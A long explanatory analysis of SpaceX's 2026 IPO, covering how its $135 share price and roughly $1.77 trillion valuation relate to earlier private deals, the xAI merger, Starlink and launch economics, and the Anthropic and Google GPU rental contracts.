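Fortune (2025) reported the share prices for July and December 2025. The December 2024 price is an estimate based on the number of shares SpaceX had in July 2025. It matches the price of $37.00 a share that SpaceX used when it granted stock to its president, Gwynne Shotwell, in May 2025.

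The valuation rose fivefold, but the share price rose a little less than fourfold. The rest of the increase came from new shares, which SpaceX issued to xAI's owners, to Musk and to the buyers in the IPO.

### Sales of insiders' shares

In the first three deals, employees and other insiders sold some of their shares. In December 2025 Johnsen, the chief financial officer, gave the price in a memo to shareholders. Because buyers in such a sale pay money for the shares, the price is better evidence of the company's value than a leak or a banker's estimate. But the company has a lot of influence over the price and who may buy, the shares on sale are usually a small part of the total, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can only decline to buy.

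The share price rose from $42.40 in July 2025 to $84.20 in December, but the business did not obviously double in value over those months. Revenue, including that of xAI and X, grew by a third over the whole year. Shareholders also learned from the December memo that SpaceX was preparing for a possible IPO in 2026, which would pay for frequent Starship flights, data centers in space and a moon base. Shares that people expect to sell on an exchange soon are worth more than shares they can hardly sell, so the prospect of an IPO may explain part of the rise. If so, the December price is weak support for the IPO price.

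On October 20, SpaceX granted Shotwell options to buy 3.5 million shares at $42.40 each. SpaceX says this price came from an outside valuation made for tax purposes. The valuation matched the July price to the cent, so the appraiser probably relied on the July sale. Less than eight weeks later, SpaceX set a price twice as high.

The spectrum deal with EchoStar is better evidence, because EchoStar was an outside company bargaining for its own shareholders. It agreed to take 261,792,453 SpaceX shares, which come to almost exactly $11.1 billion at $42.40 each. The two companies evidently used the July price too, in an agreement they last revised on November 5, 2025. EchoStar may have accepted that price because it expected the shares to rise. At $135, the same shares were worth $35.3 billion.

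### The merger with xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI mostly with its own shares. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Unnamed people gave Bloomberg that split, and some of them also said that employees had learned the combined figure of $1.25 trillion from a memo. One unnamed person told Profit (2026), a Pakistani business magazine, that each xAI share would be exchanged for 0.1433 SpaceX shares, or for $75.46 in cash for some xAI executives. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives a price of $526.59 for a SpaceX share.

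Other accounts of the merger differ. Fortune (2026) assigned the $526.59 to xAI's shares, which would have made xAI worth about $1.7 trillion. Others value xAI at $125 billion, but that would make the combined company worth only $1.125 trillion.

SpaceX's June 3 offering document supports the $526.59 and $250 billion figures. After March, the company bought back about 660,000 Class A shares at an average of $105.32, which is $526.59 divided by five. It had about 11.84 billion shares at the end of March, including stock options and other employee stock awards but excluding Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares. At $105.32 each, those 11.84 billion shares come to $1.25 trillion.

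The December 2025 price and valuation imply that SpaceX had about 9.5 billion shares before the merger, adjusted for the stock split. At $105.32 each, those shares were worth $1 trillion. That leaves about 2.3 billion shares of the merged company, worth close to $250 billion, for xAI's owners.

These checks show that the press reported the terms correctly, but not that SpaceX was worth $1 trillion. When one company buys another with its own shares, the terms fix only the companies' relative values. xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. The exchange ratio and everyone's stake would have been the same if Musk had valued SpaceX at $500 billion and xAI at $125 billion.

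Even the ratio is doubtful evidence, because Musk controlled both companies. IFR, a publication on capital markets, points out that he has merged his companies before to deal with their weaknesses. In March 2025, xAI bought X for $45 billion, which ended years of concern about X's debts. By the time of the SpaceX merger, xAI was using up about $1 billion a month. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX. An independent buyer might have offered much less than $250 billion for xAI.

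Between the end of March and May 11, SpaceX bought back only about $70 million of its own shares at the merger price. On June 3, it named an offer price 28% higher. The contract with Anthropic, signed on May 6, may account for part of that difference.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that the private deals anchored the IPO valuation, since each one gave investors a new and higher figure to start from. That is plausible, but the same sequence of prices could result from a real change in what investors expected of the company. They also count SpaceX's option to buy Cursor among these deals, but it doesn't fit their argument because it gave investors no new figure for SpaceX. The option fixes Cursor's value at $60 billion but takes SpaceX's share price from the stock market in the seven trading days before the purchase.

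### From reported targets to $1.77 trillion

Between the merger and June 3, public information about SpaceX's target valuation came only from leaks. Bloomberg's sources said on April 1 that the company was aiming for more than $1.75 trillion, and other press reports put the target above $2 trillion. The public filing of May 20 gave neither a price nor an amount, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

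A leaked target is the weakest evidence of value in the series because nobody has traded shares at that price. The person who leaks it may want to test investors' reaction or make a lower price look reasonable later. A $2 trillion valuation would have required a price of about $154 a share.

The $135 price may have come from the $1.75 trillion valuation target. To reach that valuation after selling $75 billion of stock, SpaceX would have needed a price of $133.78, and $135 is the next multiple of $5.

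The valuation at $135 depends on which shares are included:

| Shares included | Number | Value at $135 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares before the IPO | 12.52 billion | $1.69 trillion |
| With the base offering | 13.08 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| With the over-allotment option as well | 13.16 billion | $1.78 trillion |
| With stock options and employee stock awards too | 13.80 billion | $1.86 trillion |
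| The same, without Musk's restricted shares | 12.50 billion | $1.69 trillion |

At the offer price, investors valued the business itself at $1.69 trillion, excluding the $75 billion raised in the base offering.

Sources that give $1.78 trillion usually include the 83 million extra shares that the banks had bought by the time SpaceX closed the sale on June 15, so both figures are correct for their dates.

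Options and stock awards add about $80 billion. At the end of March, SpaceX had 492 million options outstanding, with average exercise prices of $27.65 for Class A shares and $8.22 for Class B. Musk held about 350 million of them. At $135 a share, nearly all the holders would gain by exercising, so these shares will probably be issued eventually. The holders would pay SpaceX about $6.6 billion to do so, which means the last two rows of the table slightly overstate the value.

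Musk's restricted shares, which he may never earn, add $176 billion if they are counted at the full $135.

These totals exclude the shares that SpaceX planned to issue for Cursor and for EchoStar's spectrum. Adding those shares would also require adding the business and radio licenses that SpaceX would get in return.

The $1.25 trillion merger valuation included options and stock awards but not Musk's restricted shares. By the same count, the company was worth $1.69 trillion after the IPO, about $440 billion more. About $350 billion of the increase came from the higher share price, and nearly all the rest was cash that the new shareholders paid in.

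### How banks usually find a price

Companies usually start with a price range because neither they nor their banks know exactly what investors will pay. During the roadshow, an investor may order a number of shares at any price or set a maximum price. The banks record these orders in an order book.

Suppose a company offers 100 million shares at $120 to $140, and the book looks like this:

| Price | Shares investors would buy |
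|---|---|
| $120 | 400 million |
| $130 | 250 million |
| $140 | 110 million |

The company could sell all its shares at $140, but almost every willing buyer would then have as many as they wanted, leaving few to buy once trading began. Its banks would therefore probably suggest a price nearer $130. If investors wanted 300 million shares at $140, the company could raise the range. If they wanted only 80 million at $120, it would have to cut the price or sell fewer shares.

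The book is useful because it shows how quickly demand falls as the price rises. Investors have a reason to hide how much they would pay, since those who admit they would pay $140 may be charged that much. To encourage investors to reveal this, banks give more shares to those whose orders help set the price, and usually choose a price low enough to leave them a profit.

### One price, announced in advance

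Until June 3, SpaceX seemed to be heading for a normal price range, because the March draft (SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus*, 2026) and the June 1 amendment both had blanks for a lower and an upper price. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Target $75 Billion in IPO at $135 Per Share* (2026) reported the single price on the morning of June 3, citing unnamed people who warned that the terms could still change, even during the roadshow.

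The price was less firm than most headlines suggested. When the roadshow opened, SpaceX said the price was "expected to be $135.00", and in written answers to investors' questions it said it would set the final price on June 11. Marex, the financial firm that ran the offer to small investors in Britain, however, called $135 a "fixed price".

SpaceX also left itself room to raise the price, setting a maximum of $162 a share, 20% above $135, in its prospectus for small investors in Europe. According to the prospectus, the company could also increase the number of shares on sale in the United States until its registration took effect. On June 11, after seeing investors' orders, SpaceX confirmed both the price and the number of shares it had announced eight days earlier.

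### How much investors ordered

Every public figure for demand traces back to unnamed people, and the figures don't quite agree.

Pequeño, in *SpaceX IPO Attracts $250 Billion in Investor Demand, Oversubscribed Nearly 4x*, cites Reuters for orders of more than $250 billion. On June 10, a few hours before the banks were due to stop taking institutional orders, Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Be More Than Four Times Oversubscribed* (2026) put demand at more than four times the available shares, which would be over $300 billion. Pathmanathan and colleagues, writing after the listing, cite the Financial Times for demand of about three times the available shares.

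The figures may differ partly because the sources divided orders by different offering sizes. Orders of $250 billion are 3.3 times the $75 billion base offering but 2.9 times the $86 billion SpaceX eventually raised. Bloomberg's higher figure may also include late orders.

Small investors seem to have been keener to buy than institutions. The Financial Times reported that they ordered about six times the shares they got, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues. They got roughly $15 billion of stock, so their orders came to about $90 billion, enough to buy the whole base offering. If total orders were $250 billion, institutions ordered about $160 billion, or less than three times what was left for them.

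The Next Web's *SpaceX’s $75 billion IPO is massively oversubscribed* reported that several of those institutional orders were for $10 billion or more, each from a single investor, and that demand had grown after investors met SpaceX's managers.

Large orders don't necessarily mean that investors wanted that many shares. An investor who wants $2.5 billion of stock and expects to get a quarter of what it orders will order $10 billion. Reports of heavy demand inflate orders further, because investors who read them expect to get a smaller fraction. Orders for four times the shares available make it very likely that SpaceX could have sold every share at $135, but they are a poor guide to how many investors would have paid $150.

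### Was a fixed price a good idea?

The best argument for the fixed price is that SpaceX already knew a lot about demand. It had briefed large investors privately since April, and the newsletter IPO Watch reports that it hosted more than 100 institutions at its Starbase launch site and its Colossus data center. If those investors had said what they would pay, SpaceX had much of the information an order book provides before the roadshow began. Estrada (2026) read the fixed price as a sign of confidence in demand in *Why SpaceX is breaking the IPO playbook*, though she added that it was "raising eyebrows among market watchers".

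A single price also reduces large investors' bargaining power. With a range, they can hold back orders in the hope of a price near the bottom, and a low final price is bad news just before trading begins. SpaceX made them decide whether they wanted the shares at $135. The single price also let small investors know what they would pay before they ordered, which was useful in an offering that reached individuals in many countries, most of whom had never taken part in an IPO roadshow.

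The main drawback of fixing the price was that SpaceX learned less about demand at other prices. StratNews Global calls it highly unusual to fix a price before the presentations and orders, because companies normally use a range to adjust the price to demand. SpaceX could count the orders at $135, but investors were not asked during the roadshow what they would do at $120 or $150. Private meetings are an imperfect substitute, since an investor who has not placed an order can name any price without consequence.

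SpaceX may have given up a lot of money by pricing its shares at $135. Each extra dollar a share would have brought in $639 million, counting the over-allotment shares. At the European maximum of $162, the company would have raised about $17 billion more, or the same $86 billion by selling about 106 million fewer shares. Whether investors would have paid that much is uncertain, and the first-day gain is only a rough test because so few shares were available to trade.

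Existing shareholders bear the cost when a company sells new shares too cheaply, and Musk had the largest stake. He may still have preferred a price slightly too low. SpaceX was about to borrow $25 billion and planned to buy other companies with its stock, and its employees and early investors would be selling shares for months. All of this would have been harder if the shares had fallen below the offer price in their first week.

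A high price was also risky. Morningstar's analysts thought SpaceX was worth about half of what it was asking, and if large investors had agreed, the company would have had to publicly cut the single price it had set. A company that sets a price range can sell shares near the bottom of it with less embarrassment.

Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that the offering attracted plenty of demand, but conclude that its structure weakened price discovery, the process by which buyers and sellers arrive at a price that reflects what they know. They mainly blame the small number of shares for sale. In their view, the offering left SpaceX's value to be determined on the stock market, where less than 5% of the shares could trade.

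The $135 price is better evidence of value than any earlier price because buyers had audited accounts and a long list of risks to read, were free to refuse, and paid $86 billion. Their orders show that investors would pay at least $135 a share for about 5% of the shares, but they don't show what investors would have paid for the rest.

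## What Starlink and the launch business earned

SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, was its only profitable one in 2025, with an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion. The Space segment lost $657 million on revenue of $4.1 billion, largely because of Starship. The segment's figures understate what the rockets contribute, because most launches carry Starlink satellites and SpaceX records no launch revenue for those flights.

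### From satellites to profit

SpaceX has to pay for Starlink's satellites before it can sell service from them. Its factory near Seattle built about 70 a week from December 2025 to April 2026, according to GeekWire. As with its AI computers, the company spreads the cost of each satellite, including the launch, over the satellite's expected life. That is five years for broadband satellites and three for the first generation that connects to phones. The yearly cost is the same however many customers use the satellite.

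If the satellites last only as long as SpaceX assumes in its accounts, the company must eventually replace about 2,000 of its 9,600 satellites every year to keep the network the same size. That is nearly 40 a week, more than half the number the factory was building.

The satellites circle the whole planet, so one that serves rural Texas also passes over countries where few people have signed up. Adding a subscriber there costs SpaceX little beyond a terminal and some customer support, so the company can profit from people who pay much less than Americans do. Where Starlink is already popular, new subscribers share capacity with existing ones, and SpaceX eventually needs more satellites to serve them.

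The number of subscribers roughly doubled in both 2024 and 2025. The venture capitalist Tunguz took the year-end figures from charts in the public filing:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers at the end of the period | 2.3 million | 4.4 million | 8.9 million | 10.3 million | 12.0 million |
| Monthly revenue per subscriber | $99 | $91 | $81 | $66 | $66 |
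| Connectivity revenue | $3.87 billion | $7.60 billion | $11.39 billion | $3.26 billion | $4.29 billion |
| Operating profit | $0.47 billion | $2.01 billion | $4.42 billion | $1.19 billion | $1.66 billion |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 12% | 26% | 39% | 36% | 39% |

The $99 for 2023 is an estimate, based on the 8.1% fall that SpaceX reported for 2024.

Profit grew much faster than revenue in 2025 because many of Starlink's costs do not rise with each new customer. Revenue increased by $3.8 billion and costs by $1.4 billion, so 64 cents of every additional dollar became operating profit. In the first quarter of 2026, only 20 cents of each dollar of revenue added since the same quarter of 2025 became operating profit. SpaceX had far more satellites to depreciate and had begun to spend heavily on marketing. The figure recovered to 43 cents in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that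 the quarter's 38.6% profit margin beat the 35.9% analysts had expected.

SpaceX also reports a larger profit figure, adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and the cost of paying employees in stock. By that measure, Connectivity earned $7.2 billion in 2025. Leaving out depreciation overstates the earnings of a business whose main assets wear out in about five years. After capital expenditure of $4.2 billion, Connectivity had about $3 billion left. Starlink helped fund the rest of the company, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls it the "cash machine" that does so, but $3 billion was less than a quarter of what SpaceX spent on AI equipment and buildings that year.

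### Why revenue per subscriber fell

SpaceX's monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $81 in 2025. The quarterly figure fell from $86 in early 2025 to $66 a year later. SpaceX calculates this measure by dividing subscribers' service fees by the average number of subscribers and the number of months in the period.

SpaceX attributes the decline in average revenue per subscriber mainly to growth outside the United States and to cheaper plans. The average number of subscribers rose from about 4.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. If the first 4.7 million all stayed and still paid $86, the other 4.9 million must have paid about $47 each to bring the average down to $66. Some of the older customers probably moved to cheaper plans, in which case the newer ones paid a little more than $47.

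SpaceX's consumer revenue still rose by 44% over that year, even though average revenue per subscriber fell, because the number of subscribers doubled. The risk is that each new group of customers brings in less money than the last while the cost of terminals, support and satellites stays about the same. Most consumer contracts also run from month to month, so SpaceX can't count on keeping the customers it has.

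SpaceX expects revenue per subscriber to keep falling for the next few years and says raising it is not a priority. But revenue per subscriber held at $66 in the second quarter of 2026, while the company added 1.7 million subscribers. One steady quarter is not enough to show that the decline has ended.

### Why the average bill isn't $143

SpaceX reported monthly revenue of $81 per Starlink subscriber. People often divide Connectivity's revenue by the number of subscribers instead, which gives a much higher figure. Starlink had about 6.7 million subscribers on average in 2025, so $11.4 billion in revenue is about $143 a month each.

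The shortcut fails because SpaceX does not count its larger customers as subscribers, even though their payments are part of Connectivity's revenue. These customers, which include airlines, shipping companies and governments, negotiate contracts with its sales team and account for about $52 of the $143. Another $9 or so comes mainly from the terminals and other equipment that consumers buy, which leaves $81 for service.

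Even the $81 only approximates a household's bill, because SpaceX counts each service line as a subscriber. A family with one plan at home and another for its camper van counts as two. The total also includes small businesses that sign up online.

The shortcut can also misstate the trend in prices. The average subscriber paid $66 a month in both the first and second quarters of 2026, but the shortcut gives $113 for the first and $128 for the second, an increase of 13%. That increase came from growth in revenue from companies and governments.

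### Companies and governments

Revenue from these larger customers rose from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $4.2 billion in 2025. It comes from mobile operators such as T-Mobile, which pay SpaceX to connect their customers' phones where cell towers don't reach; from airlines, cruise lines and other businesses; and from Starshield, a separate satellite network for US government and national security customers.

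SpaceX told investors that no Starlink business customer that had brought in more than $750,000 a year had chosen to leave since 2023, even though these customers could cancel at any time. The claim doesn't cover smaller companies, which may be quicker to switch.

Government revenue is less steady. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $175 million lower than a year earlier, while revenue from businesses and mobile operators grew. SpaceX (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.8 billion from companies and governments together, up 63% from the first quarter. That increase accounted for two-thirds of Connectivity's growth between the two quarters. SpaceX also won more than $6 billion of multi-year Starshield contracts.

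For some Starshield contracts, SpaceX records revenue as it does the work, based on the share of the expected total cost it has spent so far. A busy quarter of satellite building can produce a jump in revenue that does not repeat, so multiplying second-quarter revenue by four could overstate revenue for a full year.

Starlink has kept growing since then. Keith (2026) reported in *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* that it had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* put Connectivity's third-quarter revenue at $5.25 billion, up 69% from a year earlier, and its adjusted EBITDA at $3.5 billion. Revenue had grown only 32% year over year in the first quarter, the last for which IPO buyers could see results.

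### What the launch business earned

The Space segment is much smaller and grows slowly. Its results, in billions of dollars, were:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.56 | 3.80 | 4.09 | 1.58 |
| Research and development | 1.54 | 1.84 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| Operating profit or loss | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.66 | −1.20 |

The segment lost money in 2025 because of Starship. Research and development, which is mostly Starship, cost $1.2 billion more than in 2024. Without that increase, the segment would have made a profit of about $500 million, and with no research and development spending at all, it would have made $2.3 billion.

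About $2.6 billion of the 2025 revenue came from launch services, in which a customer pays a fixed price to have a satellite or other payload put into orbit. The other $1.5 billion came from work for government space programs, such as cargo flights to the International Space Station.

SpaceX flew 43 launches for customers in 2025, two fewer than the year before. Revenue of $2.6 billion works out to about $60 million per launch. The average price was probably somewhat higher, since some of those flights were for government programs, whose revenue SpaceX records separately.

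Quarterly results vary with the timing of customer flights. SpaceX flew seven customer launches in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 12 a year earlier, and Space revenue fell by 28%. In the second quarter it flew 10, including more large ones, and revenue rose to $962 million. The segment still lost $542 million as spending on Starship increased again.

Customer delays are less of a problem for SpaceX than for most launch companies, because SpaceX can use the launch capacity for its own satellites when a customer's satellite is not ready.

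### Launches at cost

In 2025, SpaceX used 122 of its 165 Falcon launches for its own purposes, almost all of them to put up Starlink satellites. Its own payloads made up 86% of the weight it sent to orbit. These internal launches add nothing to Space revenue, which is why that revenue rose by less than 8% that year while the weight SpaceX put into orbit rose by 30%.

Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $20 million. If the rocket carries a customer's satellite for $60 million, the Space segment records $60 million of revenue and $20 million of costs. If it carries Starlink satellites, Space records no revenue. Connectivity adds the $20 million to the value of the satellites in its accounts, then records a cost of $4 million a year for the next five years.

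SpaceX does not publish the cost of a Starlink launch, but its accounts suggest it is far below $60 million. The recorded cost of all its satellites, including their launches, rose by about $4.4 billion in 2025. Spread over 122 launches, that is $36 million for a rocket flight and all the satellites on board. The real figure is somewhat higher, because SpaceX subtracted the recorded cost of retired satellites to reach the $4.4 billion. Even so, Starlink seems to pay less for a launch and a full load of satellites than an outside customer pays for the launch alone.

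Launching its own satellites at cost is worth more to SpaceX than its launch revenue. Buying 122 launches a year at $60 million each would cost $7.3 billion. Connectivity earned $6.8 billion in 2025 before depreciation and amortization. A company with Starlink's revenue that paid full price for that many launches would eventually lose money, even if its satellites were free. This comparison exaggerates SpaceX's advantage, because a customer that bought 122 launches a year would surely negotiate a discount. But a rival would still have to pay the launch company's profit as well as its costs.

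Because of this accounting, anyone who values the segments separately can also count the benefit of cheap launches twice. That benefit is already part of Connectivity's profit, but an investor might put a high value on that profit and then add a large sum for the rockets because Starlink depends on them.

### What Starship is for

SpaceX is developing Starship partly because Falcon limits how quickly it can expand Starlink. It plans to launch its next broadband satellites, called V3, on Starship, and expects one flight to carry up to 60 of them. Each is designed to send users a terabit of data per second, so one flight would add as much capacity as 20 Falcon 9 launches do now. SpaceX also needs Starship for its plan to put data centers in orbit.

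SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average that NASA calculated at $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. NASA's figure for the first version of Falcon 9 was about $2,700 per kilogram. To get near $185, SpaceX would have to frequently recover and reuse both parts of the rocket.

By the summer of 2026, SpaceX had caught and reused Starship's booster, the lower part of the rocket, but had not yet caught the upper part. In July, on its 13th test flight, Starship released 20 production V3 satellites and restarted an engine in space, and the upper part then landed softly in the ocean.

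When Starship starts regular deliveries, SpaceX's accounts will look better even if the company spends just as much. SpaceX now expenses most of Starship's cost in the year it spends the money. Once the rocket is in commercial service, it will spread most of those costs over several years and charge them to whichever segment owns the payload. The Space segment's losses could then shrink sharply, and part of the cost would reappear later as depreciation in Connectivity.

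### How much of the $1.77 trillion this explains

When news of the filing broke in April, outsiders mostly thought of SpaceX as a rocket and satellite company, so it was natural to assume that its valuation rested on those businesses. In a first-quarter note, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that SpaceX had nearly $16 billion in revenue and $7.5 billion in EBITDA in 2025, with almost all the growth coming from Starlink subscribers.

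The estimate was good, as Space and Connectivity together had revenue of $15.5 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $7.8 billion. PitchBook overstated subscribers' contribution, since companies and governments provided 37% of Connectivity's growth that year. But the April account was wrong about the valuation, which was far too high to be explained by these two businesses.

A rough calculation shows the gap. It makes these assumptions, most of them generous to SpaceX:

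- Connectivity is worth 100 times its 2025 operating profit of $4.42 billion, or $442 billion. Large, established companies often sell for 20 to 30 times their profit, and that is after tax.
- The launch business is worth 50 times what it would have earned in 2025 with no research and development, or $117 billion.
- The $75 billion raised in the base offering is worth $75 billion.
- The company's earlier cash and debt roughly cancel out.

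These add up to $634 billion. The valuation at the offer price was $1.765 trillion, so about $1.13 trillion (64%) remains unexplained.

The multiple of 100 is a guess, and a buyer who expected very fast growth might defend a higher one. But Connectivity would have to be worth about 356 times its 2025 profit to account for the whole gap.

Starlink's later results narrow the gap. Here is the same calculation with each quarter's operating profit multiplied by four:

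| Profit used | Yearly profit | Value at 100 times profit | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.4 billion | $442 billion | $1.13 trillion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $475 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.6 billion | $662 billion | $0.91 trillion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | About $1 trillion | About $0.57 trillion |

The third-quarter profit is an estimate, equal to Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA minus $1 billion for depreciation and stock pay. Those items cost slightly less than $1 billion in the second quarter.

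The last row values Starlink far above its June level, which is too generous because the table uses a multiple of 100 times profit throughout. Investors pay that much because they expect the profit to multiply. Once some of that growth has happened, less lies ahead, and the multiple should come down.

Another way to judge the price is by how large Starlink would have to become. If it were valued at 30 times profit, it would need to earn about $52 billion a year to fill the gap. With the profit margin and mix of customers it had in the second quarter, that would take almost 90 million subscribers, more than six times as many as it had in September. It would need fewer if its margins rose or it did more business with airlines and governments, and more if it charged lower prices in poorer countries.

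Starlink could perhaps eventually earn enough to justify the valuation. PitchBook forecast that SpaceX would have EBITDA of $95 billion in 2040. But a buyer who relied on that forecast in June was paying nearly 19 times the EBITDA expected 14 years later.

Most of the price therefore depended on something other than the current earnings of Starlink and Falcon. The Next Web reports that SpaceX's offering documents attributed most of the company's future value to AI. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026), an analysis of the second-quarter results, identified AI as the fastest-growing segment, although Starlink was still the only one with an operating profit. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that AI had also passed Starlink in revenue by the third quarter.

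## What the AI business added to the valuation

Starlink, the launch business and the new cash left about $1.13 trillion of SpaceX's valuation unexplained. Most of that depended on AI, the segment with the least revenue in 2025 and by far the largest losses.

The AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Its capital expenditure was $12.7 billion, four times its revenue. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost another $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million. That revenue was barely above the 2025 quarterly average of $800 million, so the segment was hardly growing. A contract that SpaceX signed in May made the segment look more valuable.

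### From advertising to renting out computers

Until May 2026, the segment depended on its own products for revenue, mainly advertising and subscriptions on X and subscriptions to Grok. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that the segment's first-quarter revenue was about a third less than Twitter alone had earned in the quarter before Musk bought it.

Grok contributed little revenue. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that it brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX did give a separate user count for Grok in its June 1 amendment. As of March, 117 million people used its AI features each month, up from 89 million in December. If the revenue estimate is right, SpaceX earned an average of less than $9 a year per monthly user.

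SpaceX had built more computing capacity than Grok could use, and in May it began renting some of that capacity to competitors. These customers run their own models and pay to use SpaceX's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, along with the power and equipment to run them. Unlike subscription revenue, this rent doesn't depend on how well Grok does, but the customers use the chips to improve and sell products that compete with Grok.

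### The Anthropic and Google contracts

SpaceX disclosed two large contracts before the IPO. The terms below come from its own filing for Anthropic and from Verdict for Google:

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date of contract | May 2026 | June 5, 2026 |
| Capacity | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| First month at the full fee | July 2026 | October 2026 |
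| Last month | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Early termination | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months | On 90 days' notice, after December 31, 2026 |
| Monthly fee per GPU | About $3,850 | About $8,360 |

Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic does. Google may be getting newer chips, since part of Anthropic's capacity is in the first Colossus data center, which dates from 2024.

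At the full monthly rates, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year and Google $11 billion. The $26 billion total is eight times the AI segment's 2025 revenue and 1.4 times the whole company's. If both contracts run to the end, SpaceX will collect full monthly fees of about $30 billion from Google (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google*, 2026) and $44 billion from Anthropic.

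The customers committed to much less than that. Anthropic could have given notice in early August and left in early November. By then it would have paid about $5 billion in full monthly fees, plus roughly $1.5 billion in reduced fees for May and June. Google can leave at the end of March 2027, after paying about $5.5 billion in full fees. That makes about $12 billion in firm commitments, plus whatever Google paid before October. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter. SpaceX seems to count only the money its customers would owe even if they gave notice, since the two figures are close.

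*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reaches a similar conclusion about the Google contract and adds that SpaceX has to spend cash on equipment before the revenue arrives. SpaceX also had to deliver Google's chips by September 30. If it was more than a month late, Google could cancel or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

SpaceX announced the Google contract two days after setting the $135 price, which it did not change. Buyers may have paid nothing extra for the contract, or the price may already have allowed for one, since SpaceX had told investors on June 1 that it expected to sign more contracts like Anthropic's.

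### What is rented computing worth?

To account for the missing $1.13 trillion, investors would have to value the $26 billion of yearly rent at 43 times revenue. Anthropic's valuation at its November IPO, about $1.5 trillion, was 37 times the $40 billion of annual revenue it had been heading for in May. Its revenue had probably grown a lot by November, which would make the multiple lower still. Companies that lease out equipment usually sell for a far lower multiple of revenue. The valuation of SpaceX's AI segment therefore depends heavily on whether it more closely resembles Anthropic or an equipment leasing company.

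Jim Chanos, a short seller known for predicting the collapse of the energy company Enron, compares renting out AI chips to equipment leasing. Short sellers profit when the shares they bet against fall. Two days before SpaceX's first day of trading, Sen and Biswas of Reuters quoted him calling data centers a "bad business" with returns on capital in the low single digits. Companies that rent out chips have little control over rents, and their chips lose value quickly. They buy the chips from suppliers such as Nvidia, which also sells to their competitors. Chanos concluded that such companies should not have higher valuation multiples than the chip makers that supply them.

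A simple example shows how the returns can be so low. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips and buildings, rents them out for $3 billion a year, and pays $600 million a year for power and staff. It has $2.4 billion left before depreciation. Its profit then depends on how long the equipment keeps earning that rent:

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit or loss | Return on the $10 billion |
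|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $2.50 billion | −$0.10 billion | −1% |
| 5 years | $2.00 billion | $0.40 billion | 4% |
| 7 years | $1.43 billion | $0.97 billion | 10% |

With a five-year life, a 10% rise in rents would increase the profit from $400 million to $700 million, and a 10% fall would reduce it to $100 million.

The main reply to Chanos is that chips are lasting longer and earning more than he assumes. According to GMT8 Press, Val Zlatev, an investor who debated Chanos, said that rents for old GPUs were soaring. He also argued that chip supply could not catch up with demand quickly, because the capacity to make chip-manufacturing equipment can grow by at most 30% a year. Contrary Research, which studies technology companies for investors, found that rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chip had begun to rise in 2026, even though much better chips were available.

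The rising H100 rents are good evidence against Chanos, because an owner who can still rent out old chips moves toward the bottom row of the table. Contrary Research also repeats brokers' anecdotes that customers want 50 times as much computing capacity as they can get. These are much weaker evidence, because brokers benefit when customers fear a shortage, and a customer who asks several suppliers for the same capacity may be counted several times.

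SpaceX also has some advantages over an ordinary leasing company. It says it brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, while an industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data center is about two years. During a shortage, chips that come online a year and a half early earn a lot of extra rent. Fortune reports that AI developers pay cloud companies a margin of more than 30% for computing, which SpaceX can keep.

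SpaceX's overall cost advantage in AI computing is smaller than its savings on construction suggest. It built at about a quarter of the usual construction cost, according to a figure it deleted from its March draft. But SpaceX cites an industry estimate that construction makes up about 30% of the capital cost of AI computing, and chips and other computer equipment make up the rest. Saving three-quarters of the construction cost therefore reduces the total by about 22%.

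Zlatev and Contrary Research show that rents are high now. Chanos is more concerned with what happens once there are enough chips, and the termination clauses expose SpaceX to that risk. Anthropic and Google can leave or demand a lower fee if rents fall, while SpaceX can give Anthropic notice and look for a customer who will pay more if they rise. SpaceX's income from the Anthropic contract will therefore tend to follow the market price of computing, as it would in a commodity business.

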